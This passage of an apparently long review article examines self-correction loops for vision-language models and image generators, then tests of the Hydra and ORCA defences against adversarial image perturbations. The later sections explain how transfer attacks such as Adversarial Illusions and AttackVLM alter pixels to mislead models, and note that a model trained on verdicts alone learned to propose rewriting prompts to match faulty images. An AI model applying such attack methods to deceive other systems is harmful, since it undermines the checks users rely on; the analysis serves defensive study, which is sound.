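| ReVPT | 82.2 | 60.5 | 73.2 | 57.9 |
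| ReVISE, examples only | 77.9 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 53.2 |
| With rewards for answer and format | 79.2 | 56.8 | 73.2 | 54.1 |
| Adding only the self-correction reward | 81.2 | 61.2 | 73.7 | 54.8 |
| Adding only the box reward | 82.1 | 58.6 | 74.5 | 54.5 |
| Full ReVISE | 83.8 | 63.9 | 74.9 | 55.4 |

Both extra rewards helped, despite their flaws. However, ReVPT also achieved most of ReVISE's improvement over the original model, so comparing the two is a fairer way to measure what learning to correct added. Averaged over nine benchmarks, ReVISE beat ReVPT by 1.1 points at 3B and 1.3 points at 7B.

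The box reward also depended on accurate reference boxes. When Cheng and colleagues shifted the boxes at random by about 10% of their size, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 70.5%, below the 72.0% the model reached without the box reward.

ReVISE's score on MathVista fell, but adding mathematics and science problems to its training brought it back up to 59.7%. Re-examining an image helps little when the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer. In one example, the model was shown a bottle of neem oil extract and asked to classify it as a method of pest control. It answered "organic", but the expected answer was "chemical". It then re-examined the image, read the label correctly again and kept its answer.

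Cheng and colleagues also report how many of the examples-only model's tool-related failures the final model got right. This figure compares two models, so it does not measure how often revision corrects a model's first answer. It also leaves out correct answers that revision made wrong.

### Training a model to check itself

In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) report changes in both directions for a model without tools. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 examples in which GPT-4o solved a problem, checked the solution and repaired it. Some checks worked through the problem again, while others assumed the answer was true and looked for a contradiction. Models that worked through the problem again tended to approve whatever they had written, and looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. In a second stage, a stronger VLM ranked the model's own attempts, and the model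 learned to prefer the better ones.

| Stage | Correct verdicts on its own steps (%) | Errors detected (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.9 | 48.2 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| After the examples | 56.1 | 61.9 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| After the second stage | 69.2 | 69.2 | 23.1 | 2.9 |

With the examples alone, the model revised more often and changed more right answers to wrong ones. The second stage reversed part of that increase in errors. The ratio between the last two columns was about eight to one both before and after training, so the model revised more often but no more selectively. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 62.5%, though some of the gain may come from better first answers.

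*When to Rethink*, from October 2026, concentrates on the decision to revise. The method, MOTIVE, has a VLM judge its answer under five different prompts. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities it gives to "yes, this is correct", the score is their average:

s = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)/5

The model accepts the answer if the score s is at least 0.5 and otherwise tries again, up to three answers in all. Zhu and colleagues used the answer key to train the model to score right answers high and wrong ones low. MOTIVE is therefore a gate, like the ones Zhang trained for text.

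With MOTIVE, decisions to accept or rethink were correct 77.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 68.9% for an untrained check with one prompt. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 55.1% with no check, 57.5% with the untrained check and 63.1% with MOTIVE. The other two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, gained about as much.

The cause of the gain is less clear. In the ablation, reinforcement learning without the verification training scored exactly the same as no training, for all three models on all five benchmarks. Either reinforcement learning alone had no effect on the scores, or the row repeats the untrained results. MOTIVE also averaged 2.14 turns on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. With a limit of three turns, it must have sent back at least 57% of first answers, even though the untrained model was already right 80% of the time. That is hard to reconcile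 with the report that 86% of its decisions there were correct, unless a turn means something other than a new answer.

### Larger models

All the models trained in these studies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and most came from the Qwen family. Larger models are probably better checkers. Zhu and colleagues used separate InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters to judge Qwen's answers, and the larger judges generally led to higher final accuracy. A small model with tools can still compete on perception. The 7B version of ReVISE scored 92.9% on CountBench, compared with 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 averaged higher across the nine benchmarks (77.4% to 73.2%).

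The strongest recent evidence on revision comes from simulator experiments by Hwang and colleagues, not from photographs. In those experiments, the GPT-6 models almost never replaced a right choice with a wrong one. Repeating Wu and colleagues' test on models of that generation, with and without the image, would show whether this also holds for their answers about images.

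## 2023 to 2026: checking and repairing generated images

A self-correction loop can also check a generated image. A VLM or an object detector compares the image with the request, and an image model then repairs it. Many different pictures could correctly show a cat on a sofa, so the verifier has no single right answer to compare against. It can only test whether the image meets each requirement in the request, such as the number, colour and position of the objects.

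Repairs are also riskier. An image with one fault usually has many features worth keeping, and an edit can damage them. Correction and corruption rates therefore apply to each requirement within an image as well as to whole outputs. Suppose that an image fails one of its m requirements, that an edit fixes this fault with probability c, and that the edit breaks each of the other requirements with probability γ. If these events are independent, the chance of a fully correct image after the edit is

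c(1 − γ)ᵐ⁻¹

With c = 80% and γ = 3%, this is 73% for a request with four requirements and 61% for one with ten.

### An early loop built on an object detector

*Self-correcting LLM-controlled Diffusion Models* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes SLD, a system that repairs images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. In one example, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew five dwarfs when given a request for a princess and four dwarfs.

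1. GPT-4 parses the request into a list of objects, here one princess and four dwarfs.
2. A detector, OWL-ViT v2, looks for these objects and draws a box around each one it finds.
3. GPT-4 receives the request and the coordinates of the boxes, but not the image, and writes a corrected list of boxes.
4. A program compares the two lists and works out which objects to add, delete, move or alter. Here it deletes a dwarf.
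5. A diffusion model resets the affected region to noise and redraws it, at first holding the rest of the image fixed.

The loop stops when GPT-4 returns the boxes unchanged or after a maximum number of rounds. The researchers also tried GPT-4V, an early VLM, as the checker for this picture, and it counted seven dwarfs.

On 400 requests that tested negation, counting, attributes and positions, one round of SLD raised DALL-E 3's accuracy from 52.0% to 78.5%. But the benchmark graded the images with the same detector that SLD used in its loop. When the researchers put an older version of the detector in the loop and kept the same grader, accuracy reached only 63.5%, and the score for attributes fell from 74% to 71%. The older detector was also weaker, so using the same detector for correction and grading may not explain the whole 15-point difference.

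Some edits damaged the image. In one attempt to remove a person's hair, SLD also removed the face, because the software that outlines objects had selected both.

### How OmniVerifier-M1 learns to judge

In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one VLM, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, to detect and locate faults. M1 takes an image and its prompt and returns a verdict of True or False. If the verdict is False, it also draws a bounding box around the fault.

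Its training examples came from an earlier verifier, OmniVerifier, described in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025). The developers deliberately created clear faults to avoid disputes over qualities such as atmosphere. In one method, GPT-5 writes an accurate description of an image, then changes a detail in the description and marks the corresponding region of the image. In the other, software erases an object from the image but leaves the description unchanged, and the object's original position provides the bounding box.

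M1 then trains with reinforcement learning, earning one reward for a correct verdict and another for a box whose IoU with the true box reaches 0.6. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the boxes with written explanations, graded by a second language model. They conclude that boxes work better, but the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B were practically tied on ViVerBench, a test of visual verification (67.1% with boxes and 67.0% with text). Boxes had a clearer advantage in training. Each step took about a fifth less time, and because a fixed rule scores the boxes, there is no grading model whose errors M1 could learn to exploit.

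The researchers also compared joint and decoupled training as ways to combine the two rewards. In joint training, a box received no reward unless the verdict was right. In decoupled training, they made a second copy of every faulty example and used it only to train the box. They derived that if the verdict is right with probability p, joint training reduces the signal-to-noise ratio of the box's training signal to at most p times its value in decoupled training. The derivation assumes that the verdict and the quality of the box are independent, which is doubtful, but the experiments agree with the conclusion.

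| Training (Qwen3-VL-8B) | Verdicts right, ViVerBench (%) | Faults located, synthetic images (%) | Faults located, real-world images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Joint | 67.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Decoupled (M1) | 68.0 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

M1 became much better at locating faults but only slightly better at deciding whether there was one. The mazes and physics problems in ViVerBench lower its average, but even on objects it was right only 75.0% of the time, and on spatial relations 71.7%. On counting tasks it scored 56.5%, while random true-or-false answers would score about 50%.

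### From a verdict to an edit

M1-TTS puts this verifier in a loop with an image model. (TTS stands for test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each output instead of on training.) After a False verdict, M1 passes on one or more boxes and a written instruction built from basic actions such as "add", "delete" and "modify". The image model receives these with the current image, so it does not have to locate the fault itself. M1 then checks the edited image. The loop stops when the verdict is True or after ten rounds.

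M1's rewards covered verdicts and boxes but not whether its instructions led to a good edit. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that diagnosing an image and writing instructions to fix it are different skills, using 670 pairs of images and prompts in *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation*. OmniVerifier diagnosed 80% of the pairs correctly, but its instructions removed only 17% of the initial error on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, diagnosed 72% correctly, but its instructions removed 38% of the error.

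Wang and colleagues found a likely cause when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on verdicts alone. Its diagnoses improved, but it began to propose rewriting the prompt to match the faulty image, and the share of error it removed fell to 29%. They added a second reward, for which an editor carried out the model's instruction and the model compared the new image with the original prompt. The share then rose to 47%. They did not test M1, which may have the same weakness.

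### Three red cups and a blue book

Suppose a user asks for three red cups to the left of a blue book, and the first image shows only two.

In the first round, M1 returns False, with a box over an empty part of the table beside the cups and an instruction to add a red cup there. The image model adds the cup, so the count is now right, but it puts the cup in the wrong place, to the right of the book. This failure is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues report that current editors have rarely learned to follow boxes and may change other parts of the image.

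In the second round, M1 returns False again and draws a box around the stray cup. If its instruction is only to delete that cup, the image goes back to two cups, and the loop could repeat the same two edits until it reaches its limit. A better instruction is to delete the stray cup and add one on the left. If the image model does both, the next verdict should be True, which ends the loop.

The request has four requirements (three cups, all red, all to the left, and a blue book). The images before and after the first edit each meet three of them, so keeping the image with the best score would not have prevented the bad edit.

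*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that can return to an earlier image, a step absent from the published description of M1-TTS. The loop's critic can continue from the current image, go back to the previous one, start again or stop. When the request was for a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest, an instruction to make the bird more animated made it look like a cartoon. The critic went back one image, and its next instruction was for spread wings and a dancing pose. Removing the option to go back only slightly reduced the share of requests that the loop fully satisfied, from 69.7% to 68.0%.

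Edits can undo earlier progress even with a human verifier. In an experiment on 3D objects in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), a person identified the unmet requirements and wrote each edit instruction. One object initially met three of its seven requirements. After successive edits, it met five, two, three and finally all seven.

### Results on WISE and T2I-CoreBench

Zhang and colleagues tested M1-TTS on WISE, whose prompts require knowledge of subjects such as culture and chemistry, and on T2I-CoreBench, which covers complex scenes and reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen-Image generated one set of images, which an editor called RePlan repaired. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 generated the other set. Scores run from 0 to 1.

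| Image model and verifier | WISE | T2I-CoreBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, no revision | 0.62 | 0.589 |
| Qwen-Image and RePlan, untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| Qwen-Image and RePlan, M1 | 0.68 | 0.690 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, no revision | 0.83 | 0.782 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.787 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, M1 | 0.88 | 0.800 |

M1 raised all four scores, but an untrained verifier produced at least half of the gain on WISE. The stronger image model gained less on both benchmarks. The table has no row for the editor with M1's instructions but without the boxes, so these results cannot show how much the boxes contributed.

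The pattern of gains suggests that the verifier often supplied knowledge the image model lacked. With Qwen-Image, the WISE score for chemistry rose from 0.40 to 0.57 and the score for culture from 0.62 to 0.71, while the scores for time, biology and physics each fell by 0.01 or 0.02. On T2I-CoreBench, the reasoning score rose by 0.133 and the composition score by 0.037. A language model might have achieved some of these gains without a loop by rewriting the prompt before the first image. Huang and colleagues had raised the same objection to experiments on text revision.

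### Editing or starting again

A system could also use its computation to generate several separate images and keep the best. Zhang and colleagues did not compare M1-TTS with this method, but the 2025 paper on OmniVerifier compared it with repeated editing, using the same verifier for both. On GenEval++, a set of prompts about counts, colours and positions, Qwen-Image scored 67.5% with a single image, 69.3% with the best of ten and 71.8% with up to ten edits. Editing also took about 47% as long as generating ten images, because it could stop early. Its lead in score was small, amounting to seven images if each of the seven categories has 40 prompts, as the scores imply.

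Jaiswal and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with Qwen-Image, counting calls to the generator and editor equally. The requests came from the harder part of ConceptMix and combined five to seven concepts. The table shows the share of images that met every requirement.

| Image-model calls | Fresh images, best one kept (%) | One image, edited repeatedly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
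| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 |

Editing barely helped with two image-model calls but was 17 points ahead with 16. Splitting the 16 calls between two images, with eight steps each, did about as well (69.6%). In the full experiment, the advantage was smaller on simple requests. For a single concept, the best combination of editing and sampling scored 96.5%, against 92.8% for sampling alone. The budgets exclude calls to the critic, so equal budgets do not mean exactly equal computation.

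When a request has many requirements, editing an image has an advantage over generating new ones, because a generator may almost never meet every requirement at once. If each new image has a 2% chance of being fully correct, even a perfect selector choosing among 16 images will find a correct one only 28% of the time. An editor can keep what is already right and work on the rest.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, show how an imperfect verifier limits selection further. Suppose that a fresh image is right with probability q, and that the verifier accepts right images with probability τ₁ and wrong ones with probability τ₀. If the system keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an image, the odds that this image is right are

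q/(1 − q) × τ₁/τ₀

With τ₁ = 90% and τ₀ = 9%, checking multiplies the odds of a correct image by ten. An image model that is right half the time then delivers a correct image 91% of the time, but one that is right 2% of the time reaches only 17%, however many images it draws.

Xu and colleagues compared simple retries with four systems that plan, rewrite prompts or choose among image generators. On GenEval, an older and easier benchmark, retries explained most of the reported gains. GenPilot, which searches for better prompts, had raised the FLUX.1-schnell model's score from 65.8% to 69.6%. Generating an average of 2.3 images with the same model and keeping the first one that a verifier accepted gave 81.8%. That verifier was trained on GenEval-style prompts, but retries with a general-purpose verifier still gave 76.6%.

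The result was different on GenEval 2, where a prompt can have up to ten elements. Even when the benchmark's own evaluator chose the best of five images, the score was only 48.7. GEMS, a system that plans and rewrites prompts, has a reported score of 63.5. The scores come from different papers, but a gap this large suggests that selection alone could not have produced the GEMS result. Easy benchmarks can therefore make a complicated loop look useful when a few retries would work as well.

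### Further rounds

Zhang and colleagues do not report M1-TTS's scores round by round. In other systems, the effect of further rounds depended mainly on the verifier. Wang and colleagues tested this on GenEval++, using Qwen-Image and the same editor throughout. With an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as verifier, the score fell from 65.4% to 63.9% after one round and 57.1% after two. They attribute the decline to false alarms that led to needless edits. With their trained verifier, the score rose to 70.3% and then 71.4%, but slipped to 70.0% after a third round. Giving the editor the original prompt again, with no verifier, raised the score to 66.8%, but it then fell back to 65.4%.

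When SLD repaired images from Stable Diffusion, an early open model, it gained 26 points in the first round and 5.5 in the second. Jaiswal and colleagues found that gains continued for up to 16 steps, perhaps because the images generated from their requests had more faults to fix.

A loop can also make repairs before the final image is generated. Chen and colleagues' survey of visual agents includes loops that revise code as well as prompts and images. *MAGPIE* (2026) describes a loop that writes a program to lay out a scene, renders a rough version, corrects the program and then generates the image. Its success rate was 53.6% with no corrections, 61.1% with up to three rounds and 67.1% with up to six. The system keeps the best candidate so far, so it doesn't have to use a bad revision. Six rounds took about three and a half times as long as none, not counting the time to generate the final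 image.

### Model judges and human raters

Most of these scores come from automatic judges, and a verifier may miss the same errors that a judge misses, as in the SLD experiment. Wang and colleagues used Qwen models for both their verifiers and their judge. Zhang and colleagues don't name the judge for either benchmark, so we can't tell from their paper whether M1 resembles the models that scored its images. They also report no human ratings.

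On ConceptMix, Jaiswal and colleagues used Gemini models for both roles, with 2.5 Flash as the critic and the larger 2.5 Pro as the judge. But editing also beat sampling by 92.1 to 87.9 out of 100 at 16 calls on T2I-CompBench, where the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Human raters also compared pairs of images for 150 requests, with three raters for each pair. They preferred the edited image 58.7% of the time and the best fresh sample 41.3%. On questions about whether specific details were correct, the raters agreed with one another 85.3% of the time and with the model judge 83.4% of the time.

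## 2025: Hydra and ORCA test correction on manipulated images

The loops described so far checked photographs and generated pictures that nobody had altered to mislead the checker. In *HYDRA*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a loop on photographs they had altered for that purpose. Their system, Hydra, compares a VLM's answer with reports from other vision models. ORCA, a close successor by the same researchers, uses the same helper models. Both systems rely on the idea that an image altered to fool one model may not fool the others.

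### Small changes to pixels

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image's pixels, meant to make a model err. Attackers usually set a limit, ε, on how far any pixel value may move. If xᵢ is the original value on a scale from 0 to 1 and x′ᵢ is the new one, then

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Most digital photographs store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change each value by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range, a change people rarely notice.

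The attacker usually needs a model whose internal calculations they can inspect to find changes that work. In a transfer attack, they build the perturbation on one model (the surrogate) and use it against another. This can succeed because many VLMs have similar image encoders, often from the CLIP family, which learned to match pictures with captions. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack computed on the encoder alone. It takes much less time and memory than an attack on the whole VLM and still works on several models.

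Yu and colleagues used two published attacks. The first, Adversarial Illusions (ε = 16/255), uses ImageBind as its surrogate. ImageBind turns pictures and text into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph of a boat should lie close to the word "boat". The attacker picks an object that is not in the photograph and adjusts the pixels to move the photograph's vector towards that object. The second, AttackVLM (ε = 8/255), uses UniDiffuser as its surrogate. It pushes the photograph towards a generated picture of different objects, then refines the change by querying a model.

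### Is there a person in the image?

Hydra and ORCA answer questions about objects in nearly the same way. In ORCA's published example, the question is whether the image contains a person.

1. **Query.** A controlling agent asks the VLM for a caption and an object detector, DETR, for a list of objects. The detector finds no person. The caption leaves it unclear whether a person threw the frisbee in the picture.
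2. **Critique.** The agent judges separately what each reply implies about the question.
3. **Decide.** If the judgements agree, the agent answers. Here they conflict, so it looks for more evidence.
4. **Ask about attributes.** The agent has the VLM describe the supposed person. If the description mentions a brown shirt, the agent asks what objects are wearing a brown shirt. This is the test that LogicCheckGPT uses.
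5. **Query other models.** The agent also puts these questions to two smaller models, PaliGemma and BLIP, then returns to the second step with all the replies.

ORCA allows at most three rounds. If the evidence still conflicts, the agent rereads the stored replies and makes a final decision.

The agent is Llama 3.2 Vision, which can read images, but Yu and colleagues give it only text. Perturbing the image therefore cannot affect the agent's reasoning directly. It can still mislead the agent through false reports, which the agent cannot check against the image itself.

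ORCA also gives its models unequal weight. Under a decision rule that Yu and colleagues published, ORCA answers yes whenever the detector reports the object, whatever the caption says, and no if both the detector and the caption indicate no. It asks further questions only in the remaining cases. The researchers chose this rule because detectors rarely report objects that are absent, which is a good reason on ordinary photographs. But if a perturbation made DETR report a person who was not there, the loop would end before PaliGemma or BLIP received a question.

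### Why different models might help

Suppose that three models each err on 10% of questions and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the models err independently, a majority vote would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If they always err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10%. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. For example, if the models share their errors on half the questions and err independently on the rest, the rate is 6.4%.

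An attack can also make each model err more often. With independent error rates of 40%, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, so voting hardly helps. At 60%, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than a single model. Using diverse models therefore protects a system only if most of them remain fairly accurate under attack.

Hydra and ORCA also depend on their models making independent errors, although neither takes a simple vote. The models do differ in design. The VLMs tested with ORCA have encoders from three sources (CLIP, EVA and OpenCLIP), and DETR is a detector that was never trained to match images with text. However, neither paper reports how accurate the helper models were on the altered images or how often two models made the same mistake, so the independence of their errors is an assumption.

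### Accuracy under attack

Yu and colleagues compared Hydra with Woodpecker, which runs a fixed sequence of checks using other vision models, and LogicCheckGPT, which only questions the original VLM. The table shows accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions before and after each attack, without added defence. The name of POPE's "adversarial" version refers to which absent objects it asks about, not to altered images.

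| VLM and POPE version | Attack | Woodpecker (%) | LogicCheckGPT (%) | Hydra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | Adversarial Illusions | 85.0 → 73.3 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 93.7 → 87.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, adversarial | AttackVLM | 76.7 → 67.3 | 82.0 → 72.3 | 92.3 → 83.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | Adversarial Illusions | 87.3 → 77.7 | 89.7 → 86.0 | 94.7 → 86.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | AttackVLM | 87.3 → 84.0 | 89.7 → 88.7 | 94.7 → 88.7 |

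Hydra had the highest accuracy under attack in two comparisons and tied with LogicCheckGPT in the other two. But it lost more accuracy than LogicCheckGPT in three of the four. On mPLUG-Owl, Hydra started five points ahead, and both attacks erased that lead. These larger losses count against the explanation based on diversity, because LogicCheckGPT has no second vision model. Hydra's advantage under attack seems to come mainly from its higher accuracy before the attacks.

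The samples were also small. Each version of POPE had 300 questions about 50 images, so Hydra's three-point lead on LLaVA-1.5 is nine questions. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error would be about four points either way if the questions were independent, but they are not, because each altered photograph has six of them. Hydra's 34-question lead on Qwen-VL-Chat is harder to attribute to chance.

Two standard defences made little difference to Hydra. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, so both may remove part of a perturbation. On mPLUG-Owl, they changed Hydra's accuracy under attack by at most one point and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.7% to about 92%. The paper highlights a score of 96.2% for MiniGPT-4 with JPEG compression, but no whole number of correct answers out of 300 gives that percentage.

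Yu and colleagues report that under attack, ORCA improved on the VLMs working alone by an average of 20.11 points, but the gains varied widely. Under Adversarial Illusions, ORCA raised mPLUG-Owl by 34.6 points, MiniGPT-4 by 22.2, and Qwen-VL-Chat, the strongest of the three, by 0.3, or three more right answers out of 900.

On one version of POPE, the adversarial one, ORCA made Qwen-VL-Chat less accurate on attacked images. When the researchers attacked the images, the model's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 79.7% without ORCA and from 92.3% to 77.0% with it, more than twice the loss.

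### Which answers changed

The table shows which answers were wrong, worked out from the published scores on the assumption that each set had 150 questions about present objects and 150 about absent ones, and that every answer was yes or no. The arrows compare the VLM alone with the VLM inside the loop (Hydra for mPLUG-Owl and ORCA for Qwen-VL-Chat).

| VLM and POPE version | Images | Yes to present objects, alone → loop | Yes to absent objects, alone → loop |
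|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, random | Unaltered | 150 → 134 | 138 → 0 |
| mPLUG-Owl, random | Adversarial Illusions | 150 → 114 | 146 → 6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, adversarial | Unaltered | 129 → 131 | 22 → 4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, adversarial | Adversarial Illusions | 100 → 89 | 11 → 8 |

mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96% of the questions about unaltered images, a habit that Li and colleagues had already measured in 2023. Its answers therefore contained almost no information about what was in the picture. Hydra's gain of 40 points on this model came entirely from absent objects, and it paid for that gain with 16 present objects that it missed. Removing such a strong bias is useful, but a VLM without the bias has much less to gain.

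Adversarial Illusions is meant to make models report something that is not there, yet Hydra reported only six absent objects under attack. The attack hurt Hydra more on real objects, where its correct answers fell from 134 to 114. With Qwen-VL-Chat, ORCA's correct answers on real objects fell from 131 to 89.

A likely explanation is that pulling an image's representation towards a new object also pulls it away from the real contents. ORCA's decision rule would make this worse. If the alteration makes the detector miss a person and the caption doesn't mention or imply one, both replies are "no", and the loop ends without querying the other models.

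The low number of false reports is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the loops resist inserted objects. Each image came with questions about three absent objects, and the attacker may have inserted only one of them, or something else. Neither paper reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds. For Qwen-VL-Chat alone, false reports fell from 22 to 11 under attack, so this attack may have worked more like heavy visual noise than a convincing illusion.

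### How much the detector contributed

On unaltered images from the random version of POPE, the four VLMs tested with Hydra scored between 54.0% and 90.7% before correction and between 93.7% and 94.7% after. Woodpecker's results converged in the same way in 2023, which suggested that its detector was supplying most of the answers. Scoring DETR alone, with and without the attacks, would help check whether this is also true of Hydra, but Yu and colleagues did not do this in either paper. They did not score PaliGemma or BLIP alone either.

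The nearest substitute is *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance* (2024). It describes MARINE, which gives a VLM a text list of the objects that DETR found. MARINE calculates the probability of each next token with and without this list, then combines the two:

log p̂ = γ log p(with list) + (1 − γ) log p(without list)

A larger γ gives the list more influence. MARINE has no critic, follow-up questions or revision, but it still raised LLaVA-1.5 from 79.0% to 90.2% on the adversarial version of POPE. Hydra raised the same model from 82.3% to 91.7% on its own smaller sample. Most of Hydra's gain on this model therefore seems possible with the detector and no loop.

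With MARINE, mPLUG-Owl2 rose only from 71.5% to 77.9% on POPE, perhaps because a model can receive the detector's list without using it. Hydra brought every model it was tested with above 90% on the same version of the benchmark. It may help partly because its agent acts on the detector's report.

For the Hydra paper, Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama in their copy of Woodpecker, which could have weakened this baseline. The MARINE experiments also provide some evidence that it did not. The Llama copy scored 81.3% with LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered images, and the original design scored 80.5% in the MARINE tests.

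Detectors seem to be better than VLMs at recognising that an object is absent. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared YOLO, another detector, with three VLMs on objects that the VLMs had mentioned in captions. YOLO was right 90% to 92% of the time when it indicated that an object was absent, while the VLMs were right only 18% to 57% of the time. Many corrections based on the VLMs' answers would therefore have deleted real objects.

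### Test images that the detector had seen before

POPE takes its photographs from the 2014 validation set of MSCOCO. DETR was trained on the 2017 training set, according to the paper that introduced it, *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). Voxel51's dataset guides, *coco 2014* and *coco 2017*, explain that the two releases contain the same images but divide them differently. The 2014 release has 40,504 validation images. The 2017 release moved most of them into training and kept only 5,000 for validation.

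At least 35,504 of the 40,504 images, or 88%, must therefore be in DETR's training set. If Yu and colleagues used the standard DETR weights and drew their 50 images at random, DETR had probably trained on about 44 of them, along with the object labels from which POPE derives its answers. The VLMs may have trained on some of these photographs too, but DETR was trained specifically to reproduce those labels.

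Some of the labels are wrong, which offers a way to look for the effect of this overlap. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 POPE images. Among questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one photograph, the official "motorcycle" was a scooter. Among questions with the official answer "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the annotators had missed someone in the background.

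A perfect observer would lose marks on these questions and score between about 85% and 94.5% on the official labels, depending on how the ambiguous cases were resolved. Hydra scored 90.3% to 94.7% on unaltered images, which is in the upper part of that range or just above it. Its 50 images may by chance have had better labels than the rest, but a detector that had learned the patterns in the benchmark's labels would produce the same result.

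MARINE allows a larger comparison because it was tested on all 500 images. With MARINE, InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, scored 90.7% on the adversarial version, while the best of the 17 newer VLMs that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored 88.6%. DETR may be better than these models at finding objects, but its familiarity with the images and labels could also explain the lead. A fair test would use new photographs with carefully checked labels.

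The overlap mostly affects the scores on unaltered images. It could also affect the scores on attacked images, since a detector may recognise objects more easily in a slightly altered photograph if the original was in its training set.

### Captions that mention less

Yu and colleagues also had Hydra write captions for 50 images from the AMBER benchmark. Several VLMs describe each image, and the agent summarizes what their captions have in common. It then checks objects that appear in several captions but not in the summary, and adds those that the other models confirm.

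For MiniGPT-4, Hydra cut the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image from 84% to 26%. Coverage, the share of objects in the image that the captions mention, also fell, from 66.2% to 52.7%. Under the Adversarial Illusions attack, the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 74% to 38%, and coverage fell from 64.0% to 45.8%. Coverage was lower with Hydra in all 27 comparisons the paper reports, across three VLMs with and without attacks and defences.

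The method inherently loses some coverage, because an object that only one model noticed is unlikely to reach the final caption. Captions that list fewer objects also contain fewer errors, but that doesn't fully explain the improvement. Among the objects that MiniGPT-4's captions mentioned, the share that were absent from the image fell from 16.3% to 8.7%, so the remaining content was also more accurate.

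Whether this is a good trade depends on the use. Someone searching aerial photographs for survivors may prefer a false alarm to a missed person. The ORCA paper omits coverage on the grounds that the system aims to suppress hallucinations, not to find every object. Its readers can therefore see the reduction in hallucinations but not any loss of coverage.

ORCA's results are not an independent replication of Hydra's, because the same researchers produced both and many of the scores are identical, including most of those for captions. One exception is Qwen-VL-Chat's captions under Adversarial Illusions. The Hydra paper reports that 3.0% of the objects in these captions were absent from the image, while the ORCA paper reports 9.3%. The model alone scored 10.4%, so the loop barely helped by ORCA's figure.

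### Newer models and defences

All the VLMs that Hydra and ORCA corrected date from 2023. By 2025, many models recognised more than 90% of both present and absent objects on Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, so a correction loop has few errors to fix on unaltered photographs. Most of the remaining apparent errors may come from wrong or ambiguous labels. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. Of 234 such answers that POPE marked wrong, 137 were right under the corrected labels, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong.

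Researchers have started to use the corrected labels, as *Mask What Matters* (2026) does for its POPE tests on MSCOCO images. Old models also remain in use. *RelCheck* (2026), which corrects claims about objects and their positions with a detector and a model of spatial relations, is still tested on the first version of LLaVA.

Work on altered images has moved towards simpler defences and other kinds of harm. *PDA* (2026) rephrases a question, breaks it into parts and combines the answers. Like Hydra, it needs no training or access to the model's internals. It improved accuracy under several attacks, with a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) has several agents check a VLM's behaviour under attack, but it measures harmful replies, not whether the model describes the picture correctly. Neither result shows how a loop like ORCA would perform around a current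 VLM.

ORCA took about 33 times as long as a VLM alone on POPE, although Yu and colleagues had not optimised the code. A defender could use that time to run a larger model, for example, or to process several altered copies of the same image.

### Attacks made for other models

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might work better against ORCA. They argue that the test was still demanding because a perturbation that transfers between models can cause errors in the helpers as well as the VLM. This is fair, and ORCA's losses with Qwen-VL-Chat suggest that the attacks did affect more than one component. But without separate scores for the helpers, we can't tell which of them failed.

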